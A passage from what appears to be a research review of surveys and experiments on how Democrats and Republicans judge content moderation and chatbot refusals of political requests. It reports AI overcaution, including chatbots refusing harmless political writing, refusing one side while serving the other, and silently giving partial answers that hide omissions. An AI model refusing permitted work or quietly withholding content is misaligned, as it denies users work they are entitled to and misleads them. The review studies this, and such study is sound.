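Other researchers kept the type of content the same and varied who posted it or whom it attacked. Solomon, Hall and colleagues (2024) did this with hate speech in *Illusory interparty disagreement*. In December 2023, they showed 3,357 Americans short descriptions of social media posts and asked what they would do if they ran the platform. Each description combined four randomly chosen features: the group under attack (Black people, Jews, Palestinians or white people), the poster's party, the poster's position in society, and the severity of the language. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate each one's effect on the responses.

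The poster's party did not affect how willing Republicans or Democrats were to remove a post. Both groups prioritized removing posts against Black people and Jews over posts against white people, and both became stricter as the language got worse. Only Democrats were more likely to act on posts against Palestinians than on posts against white people.

Democrats were usually 10 to 20 points more likely than Republicans to act on a post, and nearly 25 points more likely to remove dehumanising posts. They were also more likely to act on posts attacking white people and posts written by Democrats, so the party gap showed almost no sign of a congeniality effect.

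Respondents misjudged what the other party would do. Democrats overestimated how often Republicans would act against posts attacking white people and underestimated how often they would act against posts attacking Black people. Republicans underestimated Democrats' willingness to act against posts attacking white people or Jews. Solomon and colleagues suggest that news coverage and interest groups contribute to these mistakes by presenting disputes over speech as fights between identity groups.

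The Knight Foundation and Ipsos also ran two experiments on free speech in general, with about 2,500 participants. In one, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that they would never support restricting anyone's speech, by about two thirds of a point on a five-point scale. Support for that position fell in both parties when the statement mentioned hurtful things said online, but whether Democrats or Republicans were saying them made no difference. The other experiment, about speech on college campuses, also found no clear difference in how members of either party responded to liberal and conservative speech.

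Varying the speaker's party is a limited test of party loyalty, because a racist post by a Democrat does nothing for the Democratic party and Democrats have little reason to protect it. Pradel, Zilinsky and colleagues (2024), in *Toxic Speech and Limited Demand for Content Moderation on Social Media*, came closer to testing loyalty by varying the party that the post targeted. In one of their studies, 3,734 Americans read a post opposing either Democrats or Republicans. The post was uncivil, intolerant, violently threatening or free of toxic language. Respondents could leave it alone, add a warning label, reduce its reach, remove it or suspend the account.

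Party loyalty mattered little here too. Neither party demanded significantly more moderation when the post attacked its own members, although the researchers saw some favouritism among Democrats. Overall, Democrats were about 10 percentage points more likely than Republicans to want some action, and they were about 6 points more likely even when the victim was a Republican. The post's content mattered far more. A threat raised support for action by 52 points compared with a post that opposed the party without abuse, while incivility or intolerance raised it by about 21.

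Their other study, with 5,130 participants, used posts that attacked gay people, billionaires or the driver of a pickup truck with Christian bumper stickers. When a post was intolerant but not threatening, Democrats were 45 percentage points more likely than Republicans to want action if the target was gay people, but there was no discernible difference for the other two targets. If Democrats simply liked moderation more, the gap should have been similar for all three.

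Sympathy for the target evidently affects how people judge moderation, even when the target's party doesn't. But Democrats wanted more moderation than Republicans even when the posts insulted or threatened the Christian driver, a figure the researchers chose because Republicans might identify with it, so the results don't show each party protecting its own side. The gap was 21 points for insults and 15 for threats.

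Many people in both parties didn't want moderation at all. About half of the respondents would have left up an intolerant post telling gay people to go elsewhere. The sample included more Democrats than Republicans, so support for moderation would probably have been even lower in a balanced sample.

### Where the preference gap comes from

The preference gap could reflect values people hold independently of their politicians or what those politicians have told them. Appel and colleagues point out that Republican leaders have presented content removal as censorship in recent years, while Democratic leaders have mostly supported it. They also cite a study from about 15 years earlier in which Democrats were more protective of free speech than Republicans. A gap that can reverse in 15 years probably doesn't come from fixed differences in personality or morals.

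*Valuing Free Speech*, Berry's master's thesis at Oxford, directly tested whether party leaders influence their members' views on moderation. The experiment had 3,181 American participants and used invented tweets attributed to each party's Senate leader, modelled on real calls for unity after the attempt to assassinate Trump in July 2024. Some tweets called for more moderation of online speech, some for less, and some for limits on speech in public places. The tweets had no consistent effect on what members of either party thought about moderation.

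That result provides little evidence about the effect of years of repeated messages, because participants saw only one tweet and Berry told them it was hypothetical. About 40 percent of those who saw a tweet could later identify its sender but not its message, and they had particular trouble remembering messages that contradicted the party's usual position. Berry also recruited slightly fewer people than the statistical plan required. The thesis is better evidence that one surprising statement changes few minds than that leaders have no influence.

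Republicans' even-handedness could also come from concern for their party. False headlines favouring Republicans are more common on social media than false headlines favouring Democrats, so even neutral rules against misinformation would remove more of them. Appel and colleagues suggest that Republicans may have come to dislike moderation because they think it mostly targets their side. A Republican who thinks this way could oppose removing any headline in the experiment, even a pro-Democratic one, out of concern for the party. The experiment can't show whether a general view about moderation began as self-interest, because it only measures whether people favour their side from one headline to the next.

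### Party attitudes since 2021

The main experiment took place during Biden's first year as president, before Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and promised to protect free speech. Two weeks after the purchase, Pradel and colleagues repeated their study of posts about gay people with 1,200 new participants and got much the same results. Since then, Trump has returned to office and Meta, which owns Facebook, has announced the end of its fact-checking programme, both in January 2025.

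Surveys since then show the parties moving closer together. Pew Research Center's *Support dips for U.S. government, tech companies restricting false or violent online content* (2025) reports a survey of 5,123 adults from February and March of that year. The questions reminded people of the cost by asking about restrictions "even if it limits freedom of information". Goldberg (2026), in *Free Speech Online*, compares YouGov surveys from 2022 and 2025 that asked whether speech on the internet should be uncensored. The table puts the two sources together:

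| Share who agree | Democrats | Republicans | Party difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology companies should restrict false information (2023 to 2025) | 81% to 73% | about 47% both years | 34 to 26 points |
| Technology companies should restrict extremely violent content (2023 to 2025) | 83% to 65% | 61% to 51% | 22 to 14 points |
| The government should restrict false information (2023 to 2025) | 70% to 58% | 39% to 43% | 31 to 15 points |
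| Internet speech should be uncensored (2022 to 2025) | 31% to 41% | 67% to 57% | 36 to 16 points |

Support for government restrictions on online speech depends partly on who runs the government. Pew Research Center found Democrats most supportive in 2021 and 2023, under Biden, and least supportive in 2018 and 2025, under Trump. Calvert (2025) reports in *Pew Survey Shows Growing Skepticism Toward Federal Censorship of Online Speech* that Republicans' support was 28 percent in 2021, and argues that people in both parties trust their own side more to decide what is false. That can't be the whole explanation, because Republican support rose to 39 percent by 2023, while Biden was still president.

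By early 2026, the parties had switched positions on whether government control of news was a greater worry than disinformation. Napolitan News Service's *79% Worry About Free Speech Spreading Disinformation* (2026) reports a January poll of 1,000 registered voters, in which 90 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans were worried about government efforts to restrict speech. Democrats worried more about the federal government deciding what news to allow than about disinformation, by 74 to 21 percent, while Republicans worried more about disinformation, by 58 to 38 percent.

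The questions about technology companies are a better guide to chatbots, since companies decide what chatbots refuse. On those questions, Democrats still want more moderation than Republicans do, but the difference has shrunk, largely because Democrats' support has fallen. None of these surveys repeated the main experiment, so nobody knows how large its party gap would be now, though it would probably be smaller than the 35 points found in 2021.

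### Which results should carry over to chatbots

Republicans will probably object to chatbots' political refusals more than Democrats do, on average. All of these experiments found a difference in the same direction, whether they used false headlines, hate speech, insults or plain statements about free speech. Because the difference appears across such varied material, it is likely to hold for chatbots too, though its size is hard to predict.

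The gap could be much smaller for ordinary political requests. Democrats in these experiments mostly wanted platforms to act against false or abusive content, and a poem praising a president is neither. When Pradel and colleagues showed people posts that criticised billionaires or the Christian driver without abusive language, Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to want action. But Democrats were 21 points more likely to want action on a post that complained, also without abuse, about gay couples in Hollywood films. Several of the refusals and reversed posts in the chatbot audits also concerned gay and transgender people, so the parties may agree that a chatbot should write the Trump poem and still disagree about whether it should write a post against transgender women in women's sports.

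The weak congeniality effects are less likely to carry over to chatbots, since a refusal is more personal than the removal of a stranger's post. It is closer to having your own post removed, an experience that may affect how people view moderation. In the headline experiment, respondents who had once had a post removed were 15 points less likely than otherwise similar respondents to want a headline removed and 19 points more likely to call removal censorship, according to the supplement by Appel and colleagues. This doesn't prove that the experience changed their views, since they may have disliked moderation all along.

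Respondents also had a reason to put party loyalty aside, because the survey told them that all the headlines were false and few people want to be seen defending a lie. A chatbot user who asks for an argument in favour of tax cuts has nothing to be embarrassed about and may feel freer to take sides. Appel and colleagues also note that their headlines mostly attacked the other party's politicians rather than praising the respondent's own, so we can learn little from the experiment about requests like the Trump poem.

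None of these experiments showed respondents a platform removing one party's post while keeping a matching post from the other, which is the unequal treatment Brechter objected to in ChatGPT. The experiments asked what a platform should do, or whether its action would be censorship, but not whether the platform was politically biased. A Republican can call a removal censorship without thinking that the platform favours Democrats.

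If Republicans judge chatbot refusals the way they judged removals in the headline experiment, they will object just as much when a chatbot refuses to praise Biden as when it refuses to praise Trump.

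## Which reasons for restricting AI output each party accepts

Republicans might object to chatbot refusals because they dislike any limit on what a chatbot can write, or because they dislike the usual reasons for the limits. A rule against bomb-making instructions and a rule against offensive stereotypes both cause refusals, but they may not appeal to the same people. Several surveys have asked Americans about such rules in general terms, but none of the respondents was reacting to an actual refusal.

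### Four aims

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, surveyed 1,756 Americans from March 1 to 6, 2024, and 1,800 Germans later that month. They asked "how important the following criteria are for you when choosing AI-enabled services", on a scale from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important). Each criterion represented an aim that a company might have in adjusting what its AI produces:

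| Aim | What respondents rated | US average | German average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The service "consistently provides accurate and reliable information or results" | 6.02 | 5.14 |
| Safety | Measures to "prevent the AI from generating or promoting illegal, dangerous, or harmful content" | 5.65 | 5.29 |
| Reducing bias | Efforts to "identify and reduce biases in AI outputs, ensuring fairness and equity" across groups | 5.54 | 4.75 |
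| Aspiration | The AI aims to "highlight and encourage positive societal values" and portray an aspirational view of society | 4.55 | 4.43 |

Reducing bias and aspiration can look alike. Suppose that 10 percent of a country's surgeons are women, but an image generator draws women in only 2 percent of its pictures of surgeons. To reduce bias, the company would raise the figure to 10 percent, to match reality. If its reason were aspiration, it might raise the figure to 50 percent, to show the profession as it thinks it should be.

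On average, Americans rated every aim above 4, the middle of the scale, but they gave lower ratings to more political aims. The high rating for accuracy is weak evidence about views on moderation, because the question doesn't mention withholding anything.

### Do Republicans accept safety rules but reject fairness rules?

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expected Republicans to oppose moderation aimed at bias reduction or aspiration because it would look ideological, and they expected Democrats to favour both aims. They thought Republicans would find safety rules more acceptable because conservatives care about security.

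They tested this with regressions, which estimate how much each characteristic matters when the others stay the same. The characteristics included age, gender, education and use of AI. They measured ideology from 1 (liberal) to 7 (conservative), and support for free speech by agreement with two statements, one of which was that people should be able to express any idea publicly, however controversial. These are the results for the United States alone, in points on the seven-point importance scale. An asterisk marks estimates that are statistically distinguishable from zero:

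| | Accuracy | Safety | Reducing bias | Aspiration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaning Democratic | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.26* |
| Each step towards conservative | −0.05* | −0.04 | −0.11* | 0.02 |
| Each step towards stronger support for free speech | 0.12* | −0.01 | 0.02 | −0.02 |

The results matched the expectation about safety fairly well. Neither party nor ideology made a detectable difference in how much people cared about safety, although the data are consistent with Democrats caring up to 0.38 points more.

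Support for restricting AI output to reduce bias varied with ideology but hardly with party. Other things being equal, the most conservative respondents rated this aim about two thirds of a point lower than the most liberal ones. By these estimates, an otherwise average American at the conservative end of the ideology scale would still support it, rating it about 5.2 out of 7.

Aspiration showed the opposite pattern. Democrats liked it slightly more than other people did, but ideology made no difference. The paper's text says that ideology predicts support for this aim in the United States, but that seems to misread an estimate of how much the effect of ideology *differs* between the two countries. Each step to the right lowered support by 0.13 points in Germany and had a negligible effect in the United States. The German results also account for much of the paper's finding that supporters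 of the Democrats and the German Greens rate all four aims more highly than other people do.

Because most Democrats are also fairly liberal, it is more natural to add the estimates for party and ideology together than to read them separately. Compared with an otherwise similar non-Democrat at 6 on the ideology scale, a Democrat at 2 would rate reducing bias 0.49 points higher, safety 0.32, accuracy 0.24 and aspiration 0.18. The largest gap is on reducing bias, where Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expected a difference, but the smallest is on aspiration, the most openly political of the four aims. All of these gaps are modest. Women rated safety 0.69 points higher than men did, which is more than twice the gap on safety between the Democrat and non-Democrat compared here.

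But the study doesn't really test the expectation about Republicans, because it compares people who lean Democratic with everyone else, including independents who lean towards neither party. A comparison with Republicans alone might well show larger gaps.

Respondents who gave the same answer may also have meant different things by "bias". A conservative, for example, may want companies to reduce bias because they think chatbots lean left. The question mentions fairness and equity across groups of people, which should make this reading less common, but respondents could still have thought of political groups.

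### Free speech and AI output

In the United States, strong supporters of free speech rated accuracy higher than other people did and the other three aims about the same. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had also expected them to be more critical of two of those aims, bias reduction and aspiration. On social media, by contrast, concern for free speech often goes with resistance to moderation. The researchers suggest that people may not equate AI output with human speech.

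Later polls give this idea mixed support. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) reports a survey of 1,000 adults from March 6 to 16, 2026. Only 23 percent agreed that an AI system that generates false and harmful political content should count as "an autonomous speaker" for free speech purposes, and not just as a tool, while 45 percent disagreed. But someone who thinks of a chatbot as a tool can still think that its user has a right to use it to speak. FIRE's *Voters strongly support prioritizing freedom of speech in potential AI regulation* (2025) reports a poll in which 42 percent of registered voters agreed that AI helps people exercise their right to free speech.

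A simpler explanation is that Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked what people look for when choosing a service. You can want a careful chatbot for yourself without wanting every chatbot to be careful, just as you can prefer a strictly edited newspaper and still oppose press censorship.

### Limits on particular kinds of output

YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026) asked more directly about limits. From January 8 to 10, 2026, it asked 1,133 adult citizens whether "publicly available AI tools should or should not be allowed" to do various things. These are some of the shares who said they should not:

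| AI tools should not be allowed to... | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend how people should vote | 74% | 78% |
| Generate realistic images of public figures | 65% | 67% |
| Generate hate speech against protected groups | 92% | 84% |
| Provide instructions for making weapons | 89% | 80% |
| Provide instructions for making illegal drugs | 89% | 91% |

Large majorities of both parties want limits on all of these. Democrats are somewhat stricter about hate speech and weapons, but the other differences between the parties are too small to distinguish from chance in a survey of this size.

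The same survey asked how major social media platforms regulate content, and 70 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans said "not strict enough", a difference of 23 points. This matches the preference gap seen in experiments on social media, but the gap was much smaller or absent when the same people judged AI output. Respondents may be more relaxed about restricting a machine than about restricting other people. However, the questions aren't equivalent. Respondents judged current practice in general for social media, while the AI questions named specific content, some of it so unpopular that the parties have little room to disagree.

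Voting advice is the only item in the table that involves an AI tool taking a political side, and it produced no clear party gap. OpenAI's current practice seems to match what both parties want, since the Princeton audit found that ChatGPT almost never recommended a candidate. In Verasight's survey, 63 percent of Democrats and 59 percent of Republicans said they weren't comfortable using a chatbot to help decide their vote in the 2026 midterms.

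Refusing to endorse a candidate is one of the easiest kinds of political moderation to accept, since it can treat both parties the same. YouGov's published questions don't cover the requests that caused trouble in 2023, such as a poem praising a politician or an essay for one side of a controversy. They also leave out restrictions that might appeal especially to conservatives. The Future of Free Speech asked people in 33 countries whether AI should be able to produce content that might insult the national flag or offend religious beliefs. Fewer than half in every country supported this, according to FIRE's *People want AI regulation*. If pollsters asked Americans the same questions and compared the answers by party, Republicans might favor more restrictions than Democrats.

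### Who would enforce the limits

YouGov didn't specify whether companies or the government would decide what AI tools are allowed to do, and people may accept a rule from one that they would resent from the other.

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) is an advocacy group that opposes most restrictions on speech, and its polls focus on the government. FIRE's *Americans worry about AI in politics* reports a survey of 2,005 registered voters that Morning Consult conducted for the group from May 13 to 15, 2025. In politics, 47 percent prioritized protecting free speech, even if that allowed some deceptive content, while 37 percent prioritized stopping deceptive content, even if that limited speech the First Amendment would otherwise protect. Republicans and independents leaned further towards free speech than Democrats did, though FIRE doesn't give the figures.

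The same voters also worried about AI content. Sixty percent thought sharing it did more harm to elections than government regulation of it would, so they are hard to describe as simply for or against restrictions.

FIRE's *National Speech Index* (2026) found that 74 percent of the 1,000 Americans surveyed in January 2026 were at least somewhat concerned that officials could use laws restricting AI-generated content to suppress criticism of elected officials. FIRE hasn't published a party breakdown of this question. Republicans may no longer be the more worried party, since polls that month found Democrats far more worried than Republicans about government restrictions on speech in general.

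Opinion about government regulation of AI has moved in a similar way. From February 17 to 23, 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 adults how much confidence they had in the US government "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence (AI) effectively". Two thirds had little or no confidence, up from 62 percent in August 2024. Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans (Pew Research Center, *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, 2026).

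Yet 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, according to a survey of 1,320 adults from June 16 to July 19, 2026, in Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Democrats may want rules but doubt that the Trump administration would write good ones. The question covered all AI regulation, so respondents could have been thinking about jobs or privacy instead of political content.

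For now, companies make most decisions about what chatbots refuse, and Republicans' opinion of these companies has improved relative to Democrats'. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in May 2026. Republicans who trust OpenAI more might assume the company has a good reason when ChatGPT refuses a request. That would weaken the resentment of technology companies that contributed to the complaints in 2023, but a company's reputation depends on much more than moderation.

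### Trust in chatbots for political information

In October 2025, the Weidenbaum Center at Washington University in St. Louis surveyed 2,954 Americans about their trust in sources of political information. Shin (2026), in *Where Americans Get and Trust Political Information*, reports that only 12 percent trusted AI chatbots "most of the time" or "just about always", and more than half almost never trusted them. There was almost no difference between the parties, although Republicans would be expected to trust chatbots less than Democrats do if they saw them as another hostile news source. More than half of Democrats expressed trust in traditional media, compared with only about a quarter of Republicans.

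Similar shares of Republicans (22 percent) and Democrats (19 percent) had also got political information from a chatbot in the week before the survey.

A newer poll also found a small difference. The Center Square's *Poll* (2026) describes a June 1 to 4 survey that asked 2,585 voters how much they trusted AI to provide accurate and unbiased information on politics and current events. It reports that 39 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats trusted AI "a great deal". That label probably combines two positive answers, since 57 percent of all voters gave one of the two negative ones. Overall trust is much higher than in the Weidenbaum survey, perhaps because the questions differ, but neither survey suggests that Republicans distrust chatbots more than Democrats do.

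This makes a chatbot's refusal different from a critical story in the New York Times, which many Republicans would distrust before reading it. On average, Republicans don't seem much more suspicious of chatbots than Democrats are, but the two parties could have different reasons for their suspicion. A Democrat might distrust chatbots because they make mistakes and a Republican because they seem left-wing, and only the Republican would be likely to see a refusal as confirmation.

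### Why people may back a rule and oppose its use

People can agree on a rule because they understand it differently. Most Republicans and Democrats in the YouGov survey opposed letting AI generate hate speech. But if a chatbot refused to write a post against letting transgender women compete in women's sports and called it hate speech, many Republicans who support the rule would presumably say the post wasn't hate speech. Pradel and colleagues found something similar on social media, where Democrats were far more likely than Republicans to want action against an intolerant post about gay people. The term "harmful content" in Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's safety question leaves just as much room for disagreement.

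People may also support a rule until it affects their own side. An abstract question doesn't say whose content the chatbot would withhold, so it can show a party gap but not a congeniality effect.

Research on online hate speech gives some reason to expect such an effect. The University of Mannheim describes a study in which people were more tolerant of hate speech from their own ideological group and resisted regulation mainly when it affected that group. But Solomon and colleagues found that the poster's party did not affect whether Americans wanted a post removed. Neither study involved chatbots.

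Abstract questions also let people support restrictions without considering the drawbacks. Respondents could give all four aims in the Jungherr and Rauchfleisch survey a 7, although a chatbot that takes more care to avoid harmful content will probably also refuse more harmless requests. The question didn't mention this drawback, and many Americans may never have experienced it, since 56 percent of the adults in Verasight's survey said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics.

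A more revealing survey would ask people whether they support a rule, then show them a refusal of Democratic content and a matching refusal of Republican content, and ask whether the rule justifies each refusal.

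## How people react when a chatbot refuses a political request

No published experiment appears to have shown Democrats and Republicans a chatbot refusing each side's content and compared their reactions, though several studies include some elements of such an experiment. In *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025) tested what AI companies block by sending three image generators prompts based on media references to the candidates every week for the last three months of the campaign. Almost no prompt was blocked consistently from week to week, and Stability AI allowed nearly all prompts featuring political figures until two weeks before the election, when it suddenly changed course. Because the blocking was so erratic, supporters of either candidate could have found examples of the other candidate getting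 better treatment. But the study had no human respondents, so it can't show whether anyone would have minded.

Other studies have surveyed Democrats and Republicans, but not about chatbot refusals. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment in which Americans compared anonymous chatbots' answers on 30 political issues and judged their slant. The Hoover Institution puts the total at 180,126 judgements, all of them about answers rather than refusals. Appel and colleagues had members of both parties judge headlines on social media from both sides.

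The remaining evidence comes from experiments on refusals in general, which did not compare Democrats and Republicans. They show how much people dislike a refusal and which wordings reduce that dislike. Any partisan reaction would be in addition to this general dislike.

### Five ways of answering the same question

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) recruited 480 Americans through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each participant used four chatbots, one for each of four risks: dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and invasion of privacy. For each chatbot, participants picked two topics from a list of five and saw a question about each.

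The questions sounded harmless, but each came with a motive that the participant had to imagine having. One of the two motives was harmless and the other harmful. For example, a participant might ask how inflation affects everyday life, either as an economist writing for a financial literacy programme or as a speechwriter helping a political group to mislead people about inflation. The chatbot then displayed an answer that GPT-4o had written in advance, in one of five forms:

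- A direct refusal declines the request and adds nothing.
- An explained refusal declines and gives a reason.
- A redirection declines but offers related information.
- Partial compliance seems cooperative but stays general or vague, without mentioning that anything is missing.
- Full compliance answers the question completely.

Some participants got full answers when their motive was harmless and one of the other four forms when it was harmful. For the rest it was the other way round, so the chatbot turned them away when they were innocent and helped them when they weren't. Everyone rated eight answers, which makes 3,840 in all. These are the average ratings on scales from 1 to 7, worked out from the published estimates:

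| | Full compliance | Partial compliance | Explained refusal | Redirection | Direct refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 5.52 | 4.11 | 2.84 | 2.78 | 2.07 |
| Helpfulness | 5.38 | 3.96 | 2.30 | 2.59 | 1.70 |
| Ethical appropriateness | 5.96 | 5.34 | 4.51 | 4.25 | 3.60 |
| Transparency | 5.35 | 4.41 | 4.25 | 3.58 | 2.72 |
| Willingness to use it again | 5.49 | 4.28 | 3.30 | 3.24 | 2.51 |
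| Frustration | 2.30 | 3.41 | 4.61 | 4.57 | 5.15 |

A direct refusal lowered participants' satisfaction by about three and a half points compared with a full answer. Partial compliance lowered it by less than half as much, and participants preferred it to all three kinds of open refusal on every measure. Participants were more frustrated than hurt. When Zheng and colleagues asked how personally bothered or distressed they felt, the average rating even for direct refusals was only 3.46.

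Refusals that gave a reason scored 1.5 points higher than direct refusals on transparency and 0.9 higher on ethical appropriateness, but only 0.6 higher on helpfulness. The user still has no answer, but the refusal looks more legitimate. Since complaints about political refusals are largely about legitimacy, giving reasons might help more in those cases than one would expect from the satisfaction scores.

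Oddly, participants rated partial compliance as slightly more transparent than the explained refusal, even though it hides the fact that anything is missing. They presumably rated what they could see. Partial compliance counts here as soft moderation rather than refusal, and people may like it partly because they don't notice it. A company that used it for political requests might get fewer complaints even though users had more reason to complain.

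Chatbots didn't use partial compliance much at the time. Zheng and colleagues collected answers from nine language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found it less often than the other ways of refusing. They also tested six models that can score answers during training, which often ranked partial compliance last. Training on such scores would push a chatbot towards the open refusals that people liked least.

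### How much the user's motive mattered

The form of the answer explained about 22 percent of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found the answer, while the motive behind the question explained 0.04 percent.

But that comparison averages refusals together with full answers, which hides how motive affects reactions to direct refusals. Adding up the estimates in Zheng and colleagues' more detailed model shows that people found a direct refusal about 1.1 points more appropriate when their motive was harmful than when it was harmless, and were about 0.7 points more satisfied with it. The researchers write that people with harmful motives reacted more negatively to refusals. Their estimates support this for partial compliance on some ratings, such as helpfulness, but not for direct refusals.

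Participants noticed when they deserved a refusal, but even then they didn't like it much. When the motive was harmful, they rated the ethical appropriateness of full compliance at about 5.8 and of a direct refusal at about 4.1.

People may care more about harm than these results suggest. The questions were ones like "How do vaccines work?", and refusing to answer them looks silly whatever the user is planning. Participants were also role-playing, and the researchers couldn't check whether they stayed in role. Someone pretending to plan a misleading speech has no victims to think about and may have rated only whether the chatbot answered.

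A political request differs in both respects. Its purpose is usually clear, since a post in favour of photo identification at polling places is obviously meant to win support for it. Partisans also already have a side, so they don't need to imagine one. Which side a refusal affects will probably matter more than the imaginary motive did, but it could still matter less than how the chatbot refuses.

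### Whether giving a reason always helps

Zheng and colleagues took three of their forms from "As an AI language model, I cannot", a study by Joel Wester, Tim Schrills, Henning Pohl and Niels van Berkel presented in 2024 at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. Users found short denials without a justification more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant than informative ones, according to the summary by Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*.

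Nahar and colleagues tested whether giving reasons still helps when a chatbot refuses repeatedly. In February 2026, they had 599 Americans read 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, each with an AI response. Some answers were correct and others were deliberately false. One group saw no refusals, while the others saw either two or four. Each refusal included the sentence "I am unable to answer that question." For some groups, the chatbot also gave a reason, either that it had found too little relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

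Participants who saw two unexplained refusals rated their satisfaction at an average of 1.23 on a scale from 1 to 5, and those who saw four rated it at 1.24. Giving a reason raised the average to 1.91 for people who saw two refusals but only to 1.41 for people who saw four, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

This could create a partisan gap in anger even if Democrats and Republicans react to refusals in the same way. In the audit by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, Claude Haiku 5.5 and two Llama models refused conservative users more often than liberal ones. Conservatives who asked such models political questions would then be more likely to be refused repeatedly and less likely to be placated by explanations, so they would end up angrier than liberals. This inference combines two separate studies, and Nahar and colleagues excluded politics and other polarising topics from theirs.

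Their reasons were also unusually inoffensive, since a user who is told that a chatbot found conflicting information has no cause to feel judged. Chatbots often give other kinds of reasons for refusing political requests. According to the Oversight Board, when Claude Opus 4 declined to write material criticising a government, it warned that the result "could be inflammatory or escalate tension". Other models gave no reason or cited local law. No experiment has compared how partisans react to these different explanations.

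Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, although they could tell that the false answers were less accurate than the true ones. If people who ask about politics react the same way, some would rather get a slanted answer than none.

But the refusals did not make participants more or less confident in the accuracy of the chatbot's other answers. A political refusal could hurt the chatbot's credibility more if the user takes it as a sign of bias. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that ChatGPT was up to 28 percent less persuasive when people read a warning that it was biased against their party. Nobody has tested whether a refusal has the same effect.

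### What users do when they can choose

People in these experiments judged answers to questions that researchers had written, whereas users of Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, type their own requests, get answers from two anonymous models and pick the better one. Pasch (2025, *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*) analysed nearly 50,000 of these comparisons and separated ethical refusals from technical ones, such as those caused by a model's lack of access to current data. According to Nahar and colleagues, Pasch found that users penalised ethical refusals heavily compared with ordinary answers.

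This evidence is closer to the experience of someone whose own political request has just been refused. But the site also exaggerates the contrast, because users often see another model comply with the same request right next to the refusal. Most people who get a refusal from ChatGPT don't see a rival's answer, so the refusal looks less arbitrary, and they have to try other chatbots to find out whether one would have complied.

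People who dislike refusals may still keep using a chatbot. *User preferences for large language model refusals*, a study from the London School of Economics, estimates from the same site's data how people weigh the quality of answers against the risk of a refusal. Companies' closed models refuse more often than freely available ones, yet they hold larger market shares because their answers are better. A Republican who is annoyed by ChatGPT's political refusals may go on using it for everything else, so a survey of continued use alone would not measure that annoyance.

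### Answers that give both sides

A chatbot can avoid taking a side on a political question by giving arguments for both. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how people on opposite sides of an issue react to such answers. They chose 20 divisive American issues, including abortion, gun control and immigration, and took 10 questions on each from Reddit posts. Some posts were neutral, and others were strongly worded in favor of one side.

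For each question, the researchers collected the usual answers of five leading models. They also had GPT-5.4 write one answer for each side and a balanced answer that gave each side a short paragraph and closed with a sentence on the trade-offs. The 7,434 participants first gave their position on four issues, then rated one answer on each without knowing which model had written it.

Approval of the balanced answers differed by less than 5 percent, on average, between people on opposite sides. It was also less than 10 percent lower, on average, than approval of answers that took the participant's own side. Stray and colleagues had expected a larger gap, and the result suggests that most people will accept a balanced answer even when they could get one that agrees with them. Approval of answers fell when the question was politically charged, which is presumably when users care most about hearing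 their own side.

The researchers did not test refusals, but they point out that a refusal could favour neither side and still win little approval from either. This fits the low ratings in the other experiments. If they are right, a company that wants to look neutral has a better option than refusing.

Stray and colleagues grouped people by their position on each issue, not by party. A Republican who supports legal abortion was therefore counted with the Democrats who agree, which is sensible for measuring approval but doesn't give an estimate of the party gap. Participants also read questions that other people had asked. Most importantly, the requests that caused the trouble in 2023 were writing tasks rather than questions, and someone who asks for a speech in favour of stricter gun laws has already chosen a side.

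### One request and four answers

Suppose a Republican asks a chatbot for a Facebook post in favour of requiring photo identification at polling places, and a Democrat asks for a matching post against the requirement. The chatbot treats them alike, and could answer either of them in four ways:

| Kind of answer | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| Flat refusal | "I can't help with that." |
| Refusal with a reason | "I can't write this because it could inflame political tensions." |
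| Partial help | A general account of what such laws require, but no post |
| Both sides | A paragraph for the requirement, a paragraph against it and a sentence on the trade-off |

Democrats and Republicans will probably both dislike a flat refusal. In an experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people rated their satisfaction with such refusals at about 2 out of 7, and there is no obvious reason a political request would fare better. But the two groups could explain the refusal differently, since the chatbot gives no reason for it. A Republican who has heard for years that technology companies suppress conservatives may see it as another example, while a Democrat may be more inclined to blame an overcautious machine. This difference is an inference from the history of complaints, and no experiment has measured it.

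Giving a reason for the refusal should help somewhat, at least if the user doesn't get refusals all the time. But the reason in the table implies that the user's opinion is dangerous, which a supporter of photo identification could find more insulting than no reason at all. ChatGPT gave this kind of reason for not praising Trump. A chatbot could instead explain that it doesn't write campaign material for anyone. That reason should offend both sides less and shrink the congeniality effect, because it doesn't depend on what the post would argue.

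Explaining a refusal as neutrality works only if the chatbot is neutral. The user can ask for the opposite post, and if the chatbot writes it, critics can cite the explanation as proof of a double standard. ChatGPT called itself neutral when it refused to write a poem about Trump, then wrote one about Biden. A flat refusal would not have given critics a claim of neutrality to quote against it. These predictions about the effect of giving reasons have not been tested on partisans.

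Partial compliance did best of the restricted answers in the experiment, but it may do worse here. Participants had asked for information, and a general answer gave them some of it. This user asked for a post, and background information doesn't give them any part of one. A chatbot that openly declines to write the post and offers background instead is closer to redirecting the user, and redirection scored 2.78 for satisfaction, compared with 4.11 for partial compliance.

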